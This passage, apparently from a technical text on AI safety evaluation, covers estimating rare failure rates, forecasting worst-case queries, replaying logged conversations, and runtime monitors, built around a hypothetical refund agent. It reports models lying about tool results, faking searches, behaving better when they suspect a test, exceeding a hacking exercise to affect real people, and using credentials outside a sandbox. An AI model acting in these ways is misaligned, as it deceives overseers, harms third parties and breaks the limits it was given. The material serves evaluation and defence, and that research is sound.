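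They also found that the rate depends heavily on wording. For one request, the model Phi-4 had an estimated rate of about 1 in a million. One of 25 harmless-looking paraphrases raised it to 19%. (Their check with 10,000 plain samples could not confirm the lower figure, but it could easily have confirmed the higher one.)

Yang and colleagues sampled much rarer failures by training the unsafe version. Their method, *iterative unalignment*, repeatedly adjusts the model's weights to make the failure more likely, with a penalty for moving too far from the original model. It needs only a signal that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely, not examples of the failure itself. For instance, to test for an agent that gains extra permissions and then deletes a database, one could reward the delete command alone.

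The main test was estimating how often a particular token appears in a short text, because the reference rate is easy to compute. Instead of waiting for the token, one can add up the probability the model assigns it at each step until it appears. For tokens with rates between 1 in 10 million and 1 in a billion, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, including training. After training, it needed only 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2 Small. For tokens rarer than 1 in 10 million, on average 95% of those estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true rate. If the true rate is 1 in 100 million, estimates in this range run from about 1 in 1.6 billion to 1 in 6 million. This is accurate enough to tell a negligible risk from a serious one, but not to support a claim about a rate close to a limit.

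*Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) presents a framework that explores rare outputs by making random changes to whole texts. When Yang and colleagues tried it on the tokens in their study, it found no examples of tokens rarer than about 1 in 100,000.

Liu and colleagues adapted a form of multilevel splitting that doesn't change the model. The method generates many answers in parallel and pauses at intervals to sort the unfinished answers into groups that seem similarly likely to end badly. It then gives each group about the same number of continuations. When it splits an answer into three copies, each copy carries a third of the original's weight, so the total weight stays correct. Early in a text, sorting by the model's activations worked better than sorting by a toxicity score, because the first few words provide little evidence of toxicity.

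On a story model with 33 million parameters, the three best versions gave averages within 1% to 4% of a reference rate of 1.24 in 100,000. The reference rate is too uncertain to show that they are that accurate, because it rests on 13 toxic stories in about a million samples and has an error of about 28%. Single runs varied by more than the rate itself, and the gain over plain sampling was at best about twofold. On Llama-3.1-8B, three tests at rates of 0.25% to 3.8% gave errors of 14% to 26%. Plain sampling with the same number of answers would typically be off by about 7% to 28%, so these tests don't show an advantage over it.

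| Work | Models | Lowest rate checked | Accuracy or saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | 1 to 4 layers | 1 in a billion | Better than plain sampling |
| Parulekar and Liu | The same | 1 in a billion | Errors vary by 0.6 to 3.1 powers of ten |
| Angell and colleagues | Five open models, including Llama-3.1-8B | About 1 in 10,000 | 10 to 20 times fewer samples |
| Yang and colleagues | 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters | 1 in a billion | Over 800 times more efficient below 1 in 10 million |
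| Liu and colleagues | 33 million parameters | 1.2 in 100,000 | At best about 2 times more efficient |
| Liu and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 in 400 | Errors of 14% to 26% |

The lowest rates in the table are for single tokens, and the lowest rates tested for harmful answers are much higher. None of these experiments involved an agent using tools over a long conversation. Each extra token multiplies the weight by another ratio, so weights become more uneven as texts grow longer. Splitting avoids this problem, but to use it on the refund agent, the shop would have to save and copy the whole state of a conversation, including orders and approvals. Methods that alter a model or read its activations require access to its internals, which a shop that rents its model from a large developer won't usually have.

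### Forecasting the worst of many queries

The shop can avoid some of these difficulties by measuring moderate risks in a test and extrapolating to rarer ones. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) starts with the *elicitation probability* of a query, the chance that one answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. A thousand test queries may produce no bad answer, yet their elicitation probabilities can differ enormously, and the highest ones help estimate the risk from a larger set of queries.

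Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only 1 query in n exceeds. It is roughly the risk of the worst query among n. Jones and colleagues convert each elicitation probability p to a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. They then assume that among the riskiest queries the score grows in a straight line with the logarithm of n:

ψ(n) = c + d · ln n

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate the score, ψ(n), for a larger n. Converting that score back gives Q(n) = exp(−exp(−ψ(n))).

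For example, suppose the shop tests 1,000 messages. The riskiest 1% have elicitation probabilities above 1 in a million, or 10⁻⁶, and the riskiest 0.1% are above 1 in 10,000, or 10⁻⁴. The exponent has gone from 6 to 4. Under the straight-line rule, every further tenfold increase in messages also multiplies the exponent by two thirds:

| Messages (n) | Exponent | Risk of the worst message, Q(n) |
|---|---|---|
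| 100 | 6 | 1 in a million |
| 1,000 | 4 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 10,000 | 2.67 | 0.2% |
| 100,000 | 1.78 | 1.7% |
| 1,000,000 | 1.19 | 6.5% |

The first two rows are measurements and the others are forecasts. A month's million messages should include one with about a 6.5% chance of getting an unapproved refund. Slightly less risky messages add to the total, and the forecast risks of all million sum to a little over one expected violation a month, although the test probably produced none.

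Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information. They generated up to 100,000 queries for each of 19 substances and used small subsets to forecast the worst query in much larger ones. When they forecast from 900 queries to 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% were that close, and the average error was 1.7 powers of ten. The other 28% must therefore have missed by at least 3.5 powers of ten on average, so a developer should not treat a factor of ten as the margin of error for a single forecast. The forecasts were too low in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

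In a second experiment, a model chose between two actions, one of which increased its power, kept it running or copied its data elsewhere. The team used 100,000 versions of the instructions that set up the model's role. For the worst version, the forecast probability of the bad choice was off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. The experiment used short multiple-choice questions, and a model might behave differently in a longer task with real tools.

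Most of the chemical and biological tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, which is quick to compute. Angell and colleagues criticise this shortcut because a model can reveal the same information in many other words. Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test that sampled whole answers and searched them for a keyword. The forecast predicted 75% of the cases in which a later query had an elicitation probability above 50% but no test query did. Both teams suggest that importance sampling could reduce the computation such tests need.

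Angell and colleagues also made their own forecasts, using importance sampling to estimate the risk of each query. They accurately predicted the worst risk among unseen queries, but their test was easier. They randomly split 7,725 paraphrases, using 30% for evaluation and 70% to check the forecasts, so the unseen set was only about twice as large as the evaluation set. Most of the unseen queries were also rewordings of requests in the evaluation set.

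The straight line comes from *extreme value theory*, the statistics of maxima. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many independent draws follows one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume the *Gumbel* type, for which the line is approximately straight at the extreme end. They support this choice with an analogy to how language models improve with more training, and with the fit to their data. The other two types would bend the line. If no message could have more than a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the shop's 6.5% forecast would be 65 times too high. If the line bent upwards, the forecast would be too low.

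The forecast also requires the ten highest scores to come from the same population as the worst queries in deployment. Suppose 1 message in 50,000 contains a trick that always works on the refund agent. A test of 1,000 messages has only a 2% chance of including one, and the other scores wouldn't reveal it. The shop would expect about one violation a month, but the trick would cause about 20 more. If someone posted the trick on a forum, the number could be far higher, and the forecast would miss the increase because it assumes next month's messages come from the same distribution as the test. Jones and colleagues didn't study such shifts. They suggest updating the forecasts with queries from real use as they come in, which would at least show when the riskiest messages had begun to change.

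## Predicting failure rates by replaying past use

Before a shop switches its agent to a new language model, it can replay real conversations from its logs, which hold a million a month, and see how the new model would have replied. This saves it from having to invent test messages. OpenAI has tried this on its own models and compared the forecasts with what happened after release.

### Why chosen test prompts give the wrong rate

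Developers usually test a model on prompts chosen to be difficult. OpenAI's "Challenging Prompts", for example, are real messages that led earlier models to misbehave. These prompts help find weaknesses, but the failure rate on them differs from the rate in deployment. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) reports both rates for several OpenAI models. GPT-5.4 produced forbidden sexual content on 6.7% of the relevant Challenging Prompts, but in 0.11% of its replies to real users.

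Dividing every test result by 60 would not reliably predict failure rates in real use. For help with non-violent crime, GPT-5.4's failure rate was 0.0% in the test and 11.4 per 100,000 replies in real use. The two rates can also move in opposite directions. Between GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, failures involving violent crime fell by half in the test but rose by a quarter in real use.

A model may also recognise a test and behave differently, which researchers call *evaluation awareness*. Suppose the refund agent breaks R1, the rule on approvals, in 10 of every 100,000 conversations it takes to be real, but in only 1 of every 100,000 it takes to be tests. If it recognises 90% of the tests, the shop will measure:

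0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.9 violations per 100,000

With real customers the rate is 10, about five times higher. Running more tests would only measure the 1.9 more precisely.

### Replaying a conversation with a new model

Williams and colleagues call their method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

1. Pick users' messages at random from recent conversations with the old model. Keep each conversation up to that message and delete the rest.
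2. Have the new model write the next reply.
3. Run an automated audit of the replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has listed yet.
4. Fix a grader for each known kind of misbehaviour, in this case a language model with written instructions. The share of replies it flags is the forecast.
5. After release, apply the same graders to the new model's real conversations and compare the rates.

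Because the messages come from real use, common situations appear more often than rare ones, and nobody has to guess the proportions. The last step also tests the forecast, but it doesn't test the grader's accuracy. A grader that misses half of all violations would do so both before and after release, so the predicted and observed rates could still agree.

The rates are per reply, not per conversation. If each of the shop's conversations contains eight replies and the agent breaks R1 in 1 reply in 100,000, a month of a million conversations will contain about 80 violations, not 10.

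The method also replays only one reply at a time. The earlier replies in each conversation come from the old model, so the replay can miss situations that only the new model would create. For example, if the new refund agent starts offering store credit, customers will haggle over it, and no old conversation contains that haggling. In preliminary experiments, however, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates.

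### Testing the forecasts on four releases

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations with four GPT-5-series models, from August 2025 to March 2026. The team removed identifying information and tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour, from hate speech to lying about what a tool had returned. They excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, users who had not let OpenAI use their data to improve models, and traffic from other companies' software. A refund agent built on an OpenAI model would fall in the last group, so the results don't directly cover it.

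For the three earlier models, the analysis was retrospective. For GPT-5.4, the team registered its forecasts before release, on 6 March 2026, along with three hypotheses:

- The forecasts would be more accurate than assuming that each rate stays the same as for the previous model.
- They would be more accurate than estimates based on Challenging Prompts, which exist for nine of the categories.
- No new kind of misaligned behaviour would occur in more than about 0.003% of replies.

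The team later improved the simulation and registered its final forecasts on 20 April, after the release but a day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes.

For categories whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with 7 of 13 for Challenging Prompts. These cases cover three releases and the nine categories with Challenging Prompts. Three of the 13 concern extremism, where every model scored 0.0% on Challenging Prompts, so that test predicted no change, which the team counted as wrong. Without those three, the replay was correct in 9 of 10 cases and Challenging Prompts in 7 of 10. For smaller changes, neither method did much better than chance, with 8 of 14 correct for the replay and 9 of 14 for Challenging Prompts.

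Predicting the rates themselves was harder. These are some of the results for GPT-5.4, per 100,000 replies:

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real rate | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent crime | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
| Extremism | 0.9 | 1.3 | 4.6 |
| Stating facts it believes false | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
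| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

In *calculator hacking*, the model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as though it had run a search. Its forecast rate was 21 times too low, the largest error in the GPT-5.4 study.

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5 across the releases, but for GPT-5.4's 20 categories, assuming no change from GPT-5.2 also gives a median error of about 1.5. The correlation of 0.91 between predicted and real rates (on a logarithmic scale) is also less impressive than it looks, because some behaviours are hundreds of times more common than others, so any forecast that gets their rough order right will correlate well.

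To compare methods formally, the team used a standard penalty. If a behaviour appears in K of N replies and the forecast rate was p, the penalty is:

−[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)] / N

A forecast gets a smaller penalty when it assigns a higher probability to the observed count. The replay had a smaller penalty than "no change" in 11 of the 20 categories, but its average penalty was slightly larger (p = 0.66), so the results did not support the first hypothesis. A few common behaviours dominate this average. The replay's large gain on lying about tools almost cancelled its loss on false statements, and calculator hacking accounts for most of the remaining deficit.

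The replay did better than Challenging Prompts in six of nine categories (p = 0.047). The blinded analysis had it doing better in eight (p = 0.006), but after seeing the outcomes, Williams and colleagues found and corrected a mistake that had made the Challenging Prompts estimates look worse than they were. They therefore don't treat the final result as confirmatory.

The team attributes the weak overall result partly to many of GPT-5.4's rates being close to GPT-5.2's. Among the 11 categories whose rates changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the replay forecast beat a forecast of no change in eight. A developer can't know before launch which categories will change, so it is more useful to check the forecast's predictions of large changes. In eight categories, the forecast for GPT-5.4 differed from GPT-5.2's real rate by a factor of at least 1.5, and in five of these the real rate moved in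 the predicted direction. Comparing the new model's replay with a replay of the old model, as the team did when predicting directions, would be safer because any bias common to both replays cancels out.

### Separating a poor simulation from changed inputs

A forecast can be wrong because the simulation differs from the real service, or because users write different things after the release. To separate the two, Williams and colleagues also replayed GPT-5.4 on its own real conversations. Write r(5.4 → 5.2) for the rate when GPT-5.4 replies to GPT-5.2's users, r(5.4 → 5.4) for the rate when it replies to its own users in the simulation, and r(5.4) for its real rate. Then:

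r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4) = [r(5.4 → 5.2) / r(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r(5.4 → 5.4) / r(5.4)]

The first ratio on the right measures the effect of changed inputs, because the model and the simulation are the same in both rates. The second measures the effect of the simulated environment, because the model and its users are the same. If changed inputs double the estimate and the simulation halves it, the two errors cancel and the forecast is exactly right.

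The largest errors came mainly from the simulated environment. With a perfect simulation, the worst estimate would have been off by a factor of about 2.5 instead of 21. The team suspects the main cause was generating replies with different software from the real service, and has since fixed this.

The small effect of changed inputs is encouraging, but it was measured across successive versions of one chatbot, and a major new feature could change what users ask for much more. Failure rates typically varied more from week to week under a single model than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also changing the models' standing instructions during those weeks. Williams and colleagues had sampled from long periods and now think recent conversations might work better, so the shop would probably not want to use October's logs to forecast January's refund claims.

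### Behaviours too rare for a replay

The third hypothesis, on new kinds of misbehaviour, shows how rare a behaviour can be before an audit is likely to miss it. The team assumed that its audit would notice any new behaviour that appeared at least ten times among about 700,000 real replies from GPT-5.4. A behaviour that occurred in 0.00286% of replies, or about 1 in 35,000, would appear 20 times on average and have a 0.5% chance of appearing fewer than ten times. With up to ten such behaviours, the chance of missing at least one would be at most 5%. A behaviour that occurred in 1 in 100,000 replies would appear seven times on average and have about a 17% chance of appearing at least ten times.

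The audit found nothing new in GPT-5.4, which fits the hypothesis. The weak point is the assumption that the audit never misses a behaviour that appears ten times. The only evidence of its sensitivity is a retrospective test on simulated conversations, which showed that it would have caught calculator hacking before GPT-5.1 was released. Calculator hacking was fairly common, so the test is weak evidence that the audit would catch rarer behaviours.

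For known behaviours, OpenAI doesn't expect the method to measure rates below 1 in 200,000 messages. Even above this limit, a confidence bound doesn't account for differences between the simulation and the real service. For failures rarer than this limit, the shop could apply importance sampling to the replayed conversations.

### Replaying agents that use tools

An agent's next step depends on what its tools return. During a replay, the refund agent might look up an order that has changed since the original run. The shop also can't connect the new model to its live payment system, because the model could then pay unapproved refunds, the very harm the test is meant to predict.

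To address this problem, Williams and colleagues took about 120,000 coding sessions in which OpenAI employees had used an agent based on GPT-5.4, and replayed the final turn of each with GPT-5.5. Another language model simulated the tools' responses. To make these responses realistic, they gave the simulator the original session, a copy of the code as it stood at the time, a database of past tool calls with their results, and read-only access to network services.

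They then showed another model pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose the simulated session 11.6% of the time without the extra material and 49.5% of the time with all of it, close to the 50% expected from guessing. A stronger judge might still find differences. When the team replayed GPT-5.4 on its own sessions, the rates of misbehaviour were also close to the real ones. From the replays, the team forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave more than GPT-5.4 in most categories, but the paper doesn't compare this forecast with GPT-5.5's real behaviour.

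The refund agent might be easier to simulate than a coding agent, because it has few tools and the shop can restore a copy of its order database from any past date.

### What outsiders can do with public conversations

Normally, only the company that runs a service has its logs. *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?*, a companion post to the OpenAI study, explains that laboratories usually can't share logs with outside researchers because the logs are private. Williams and colleagues therefore repeated the replay with WildChat, a public collection of conversations that volunteers had with GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in 2023 and 2024.

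Forecasts based on 100,000 of these conversations for each of three models were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. They correctly predicted which of two models would misbehave more in 63.9% of comparisons, where guessing would give 50%. Outsiders usually can't see a model's private reasoning either, and some graders rely on it. Hiding it from those graders raised the average error from a factor of 2.5 to a factor of 3.1, though the difference could be due to chance.

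An outside auditor could use WildChat to get a rough idea of which misbehaviours are common. But its conversations come from ChatGPT users, so it may suit OpenAI's models better than others, and it contains nothing like a modern agent's use of tools.

### Models that suspect a test

Replay greatly reduced evaluation awareness in GPT-5.2. To measure this awareness, the team asked a separate copy of GPT-5.2 whether each record came from a test. They also searched the model's reasoning for statements that someone was testing its alignment and, separately, for any reasoning about oversight.

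| Material | Judged to be a test | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning about oversight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Replayed conversations | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for hidden goals and deception | 99.99% | 26.8% | 61.9% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.2% | 76.0% |

The judge relied mostly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. Its mistakes on real conversations often involved people trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork. The replayed conversations prompted slightly less suspicion than the real ones. A reply in the online discussion of *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* suggests that tool failures and other surprises make models suspect a test, and that replays without simulated tools contain fewer such surprises.

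Newer models are more likely than GPT-5.2 to suspect that they are being evaluated. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) presents results from its tests of models before release. In 96% of runs of one test, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated, according to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings.

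A model that considers whether it is being tested may not act on that thought. Anthropic's audit of Mythos 5.2 looked inside the model for signs that awareness of a test had influenced a specific choice, and found them in 43% of transcripts, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company did not report whether this influence made the behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

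*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment suggesting that models can behave very differently when told they are being tested. Models were given a task designed to tempt them into cheating, with and without an opening line that called it part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The line cut the cheating rate of Claude Fable 5.2 (Mythos 5.2 with added safeguards) from 34% to 7%, but that of its predecessor, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. The author calls the work tentative, and the comparison uses a single task, but a fivefold drop is enough to make a test result useless as a forecast of real behaviour.

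Models can also mistake reality for a test. In July 2026, AISI gave an earlier model, Mythos 5, a hacking exercise on a simulated network, with access to the real internet. In 9 of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations (Anthropic, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident*, 2026). In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026), Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues recreated the situation in simulation and found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said an attack would harm real people. The researchers therefore recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model seems to think nothing is real.

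### What a rate from a weakened sandbox predicts

A *sandbox* is an isolated environment that limits what an agent can reach. In November 2026, Anthropic tested its models in a sandbox it had deliberately weakened. Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 3.1% of scenarios, compared with 3.3% for Claude Opus 5.5 and 39% for Mythos 5 (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

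The 3.1% doesn't mean that the model would do this in 3.1% of real sessions, because the testers built the opportunity into the scenarios. The real rate also depends on how often an opportunity arises:

real rate = chance of an opportunity × chance that the model takes it

Suppose 1 in 10,000 of the shop's conversations gives the agent access to a password it shouldn't use. The shop can expect about three incidents a month with a model that uses the password in 3.1% of these cases, and 39 with a model that does so in 39% of them. If the agent never has access to such a password, there will be none with either model.

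The drop from 39% to 3.1% is good evidence that Mythos 5.2 takes fewer such opportunities under these test conditions. It is less clear how much of the drop would carry over to real use. Mythos 5.2's outputs mentioned suspicion of a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict. The difference between 3.1% and 3.3% is too small to rank the two models, since distinguishing it from chance would take about 60,000 scenarios per model.

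The shop can estimate the other factor, the chance of an opportunity, by searching its logs for conversations in which the agent could have reached a password. To estimate the chance that the agent takes such an opportunity, the shop could replay those conversations with the new model and a simulated payment system. This test would at least use the shop's own tasks and customers.

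## What a runtime monitor can detect and prevent

A *runtime monitor* checks a conversation as it happens, so it can catch violations that earlier tests and forecasts did not predict.

### Turning a formula into a monitor

While a trace is still growing, it may be too early to tell whether the trace will satisfy a rule. *Runtime Verification for LTL and TLTL*, by Bauer, Leucker and Schallhart, therefore uses three verdicts. The rule is *kept for good* if every possible continuation of the trace satisfies it, *broken* if none does, and *undecided* otherwise.

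They also show how to build a monitor from any formula in linear temporal logic. Software translates the formula and its negation into two automata, which are simple machines that change state with each event. It marks the states in each automaton from which an acceptable continuation still exists. The monitor runs both automata side by side. If the automaton for the formula can no longer be in a marked state, the rule is broken. If the automaton for the negation can no longer be in one, no later event can break the rule. The software then merges equivalent states to produce the smallest possible monitor, which reaches each verdict as early as the trace allows.

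For R1 and a single order, the monitor has three states:

| State | Verdict | After a payment above $100 | After an approval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No approval yet | Undecided | Broken | Approved |
| Approved | Kept for good | Approved | Approved |
| Broken | Broken | Broken | Broken |

"Approved" is final because the shop decided that an approval covers any later refund on the same order. If approvals expired after 30 days, a later payment could still break the rule, so the verdict would remain undecided.

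R1 applies to all orders, so the monitor runs a copy of this machine for each one. In practice, this means keeping a list of approved orders:

| Time | Event | Order 12 | Order 17 | R1 as a whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | pay(12, 40) | Undecided | Undecided | Undecided |
| 10:05 | approve(17) | Undecided | Kept for good | Undecided |
| 10:20 | pay(17, 150) | Undecided | Kept for good | Undecided |
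| 10:30 | pay(12, 150) | Broken | Kept for good | Broken |

R1 as a whole is never permanently satisfied while new orders can arrive. For a single conversation, whether R1 was kept is settled when the conversation closes and no more payments can follow. Bollig (2026) proves in the lecture notes *Runtime Verification* that a definite verdict is permanent.

In the worst case, the monitor's size grows doubly exponentially with the length of the formula. Bauer and colleagues found no such growth when they tried their method on 97 formulas from real projects. For 54 of them, the monitor had roughly as many states as the formula had symbols. For the other 43, it had one state and always returned "undecided".

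### Rules that no monitor can settle

No finite trace can permanently satisfy or violate those 43 formulas. *Time for Timed Monitorability* (2025) gives the example "every request is eventually granted". However long the trace, a pending request might still be granted, and a future one might never be. The paper shows that software can identify such rules in advance, including rules about real time, so nobody wastes effort monitoring them. According to *On the monitorability of linear-time timed logics* (2026), the first work on the question for timed rules appeared in 2025.

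A rule is *monitorable* if, whatever has happened so far, some continuation would lead to a definite verdict. All safety properties are monitorable, as are rules that a finite trace can permanently satisfy, such as "the agent eventually sends a receipt", and some rules of neither kind. For example, the shop might require that either a manager eventually reviews a case or the agent uses only approved wording throughout. A review at any time would satisfy this rule. But if the agent departs from the approved wording and no manager ever reviews the case, the rule is violated and the monitor never reaches a verdict. A monitor is certain to catch every violation only if the rule is a safety property.

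A monitor must also have the necessary information. Bollig analyses what an observer can infer about hidden events from visible ones, given a model of the system. Suppose a clerk pays a refund by hand and the payment log doesn't record it. If the payment always appears on the next morning's bank statement, the monitor can detect a breach of R2, the daily limit, one day late. If the statement can take any length of time to arrive, the monitor will detect the breach eventually, but the shop can't predict when. If the payment leaves no visible sign, no monitor can detect it.

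### What halting can enforce

To prevent an AI agent from issuing an unapproved refund, a runtime monitor has to stop it before the payment goes out. Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) works out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only watch a system and halt it.

A monitor that only watches and halts a system checks one execution trace at a time, so any rule it enforces must apply to individual traces. It has no access to future events, so it must stop any trace that currently violates the rule, even if later events would have brought the trace back into compliance. It must also stop every bad trace after finitely many events. Only safety properties meet all these conditions, so the monitor can enforce no others.

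A monitor that can only halt the program can't enforce every safety property. Schneider's example is a rule that nobody may wait more than a fixed number of seconds for a resource. Time keeps passing after the program halts, so the wait continues. Halting would work if the limit were a number of program steps.

*Enforceable Security Policies Revisited* (Basin, Jugé and colleagues, 2012) made this precise by separating the actions a monitor can prevent from those it can only observe. A monitor can enforce "no login for three time units after a failure" because it can block the login. It can't enforce "every request must lead to a delivery within three time units" because the passage of time breaks this rule, and the monitor can only observe time passing. The shop's promise to pay within five working days has the same problem. A monitor could remind staff on the fourth day, but it couldn't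 make them pay.

A monitor could also enforce R1 by stopping every payment. Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, in *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (2005), therefore require a monitor to be both *sound* and *transparent*. A sound monitor lets through only what obeys the rule, and a transparent one leaves executions that already obey the rule unchanged.

### Holding back and inserting actions

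Ligatti and colleagues studied monitors that can also suppress actions or insert new ones. Suppose every refund needs an audit record, and the agent may write it before or after paying. If the agent pays first, the trace violates the rule until the record appears. A monitor that can only halt the agent would have to stop it at the payment, but an editing monitor can hold the payment until the agent writes the record, then release both.

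This technique works for what Ligatti and colleagues call *renewal properties*. An endless trace satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its beginnings do. All safety properties qualify, and so do some liveness properties, such as "a program that does anything must eventually perform an audit". The monitor can't force the program to perform the audit, but it can hold back all the program's actions until the audit happens, so a program that never performs it has no effect on the outside world.

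The technique fails if an outside party must respond to the action before the agent can continue. A monitor can't hold back an email while the agent waits for the reply, as Ligatti and colleagues point out. It also can't hold back a refund if the agent's next step depends on the bank's confirmation.

Kekatos and colleagues instead apply each proposed action to a copy of the system's state, check the result, and carry out the action only if the rules allow it. They tested this on 400 simulated missions in which a simple planning program, with no data-sharing rules built in, had to deliver a casualty's medical record. Without the check, the program delivered the record in every mission but broke the rules in 77% of them. With the check, it never broke the rules and delivered the record in 85% of missions. In the other 15%, no permitted facility was within reach, so the rules themselves prevented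 delivery, not false alarms.

### Switching to a fallback in time

Stopping a physical machine may be dangerous, so the monitor needs a safe alternative. The *Simplex architecture* combines an untrusted controller, which may be a neural network, with a simple, trusted fallback and a rule for switching between them.

The switch has to happen while the fallback can still keep the system inside its envelope. Engineers call the states where this is possible the *recoverable region*. Suppose the taxi must stay at least 2 metres from a stationary pedestrian, and the fallback reduces its speed by at least 4 metres per second each second. From speed v, the taxi then stops within v²/8 metres, so at distance d it is recoverable if:

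d − v²/8 ≥ 2

At 10 metres per second, d must be at least 14.5 metres. The monitor must switch before the taxi is that close, because it checks only at intervals. Suppose it checks every 0.1 seconds, and the untrusted controller can accelerate the taxi by up to 3 metres per second each second. Before the next check, the taxi could travel 1.0 metres and reach 10.3 metres per second, from which it needs 13.3 metres to stop. The monitor must therefore switch at 2 + 13.3 + 1.0 = 16.3 metres. If it checked every 0.5 seconds, it would have to switch at 23.9 metres.

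The general rule is to leave the untrusted controller in charge only if every state it could reach before the next check is recoverable. A taxi that starts in the recoverable region then never leaves it, because either the check has confirmed that the next state is recoverable or the fallback is in control and keeps the taxi recoverable. The proof assumes nothing about the untrusted controller except its maximum acceleration.

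For more complicated machines, Yang, Islam and colleagues use the barrier certificates described earlier to find the recoverable region in *A Simplex Architecture for Hybrid Systems using Barrier Certificates*. The fallback may also need to correct a dangerous course within a set time. Adhikary and Dey (2026) note in *Safe Controller Synthesis Using Lyapunov-based Barriers for Linear Hybrid Systems* that existing methods for designing fallbacks set no real-time deadline for this.

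*Shielding* applies the same idea to individual actions. A shield allows any action that is certain to keep the system recoverable and blocks or replaces the others. To find the recoverable states, software starts with all states inside the envelope and removes those where no action is certain to keep the system in the remaining set. It repeats this step until no more states need to be removed.

This approach can enforce R2 even if the shop's clerks make payments that the monitor can't block, provided those payments have a limit. Suppose clerks may pay out up to $1,000 a day. Let t be the total paid so far and c the amount the clerks may still pay. The state is recoverable if t + c is below $10,000. If t is $9,300 and c is $600, the shield allows the agent to refund $80, because the day's total can then reach at most $9,980. It blocks a refund of $150, which would bring the total to only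 $9,450, because the clerks' remaining payments could then raise it to $10,050.

### Predicting a violation

The switching rule for the taxi depends on known limits for braking and acceleration. When those limits aren't known, a *predictive monitor* can use past runs to learn when a violation is likely. Its predictions will sometimes be wrong, but *conformal prediction* can put a margin of error on them, whatever model produces them.

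Suppose a neural network predicts, once per trip, the margin by which the taxi will stay above its 2-metre limit over the next five seconds. For 199 past trips, engineers subtract the actual margin from the predicted one, so a positive result means the network overestimated the margin. They sort the results and take the 190th smallest, say 0.8 metres. On a new trip, the monitor subtracts 0.8 metres from the prediction and raises an alarm if the result is negative. A prediction of 0.6 metres would therefore trigger an alarm, while 1.1 metres would not.

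If the new trip comes from the same distribution as the other 199, its error is equally likely to have any rank among the 200, so the chance that it is no larger than the 190th smallest past error is at least 190/200, or 95%. In general, for n past runs and an accepted error rate δ, engineers take the past error whose rank, counting from the smallest, is (n + 1)(1 − δ), rounded up.

This guarantee covers 95% of all trips, so it doesn't ensure that the monitor catches 95% of violations. If only 1 trip in 1,000 leads to a violation, every violation could fall among the 5% of trips that the guarantee doesn't cover. To guarantee a detection rate for violations, engineers have to calibrate on past trips that ended in one. For example, they could set the alarm at the lowest warning score that any of those trips received. With n such trips, the chance of missing the next violation is at most 1/(n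 + 1), so guaranteeing 95% detection this way requires at least 19 past violations, which may be hard to find when violations are rare.

The guarantee also covers only one prediction per trip, and a monitor that makes a new prediction every 0.1 seconds has many chances to be wrong. Engineers can allow for this by calculating the margin from the largest error in each past trip, so that it covers every prediction in a new trip with 95% probability. But if the taxi brakes after an alarm, the rest of the trip may no longer resemble the past trips, and the guarantee may not apply to later predictions.

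### What enforcement guarantees

A monitor that can block actions offers a stronger guarantee than any test, namely that no run will break the rule, whatever customers do. It depends on four conditions:

- The monitor receives every relevant event, and the agent can't tamper with the monitor or its input.
- The specification matches the rule that the shop intended, and the event labels are correct.
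- The monitor can act before the violation happens.
- The action it takes instead is itself safe.

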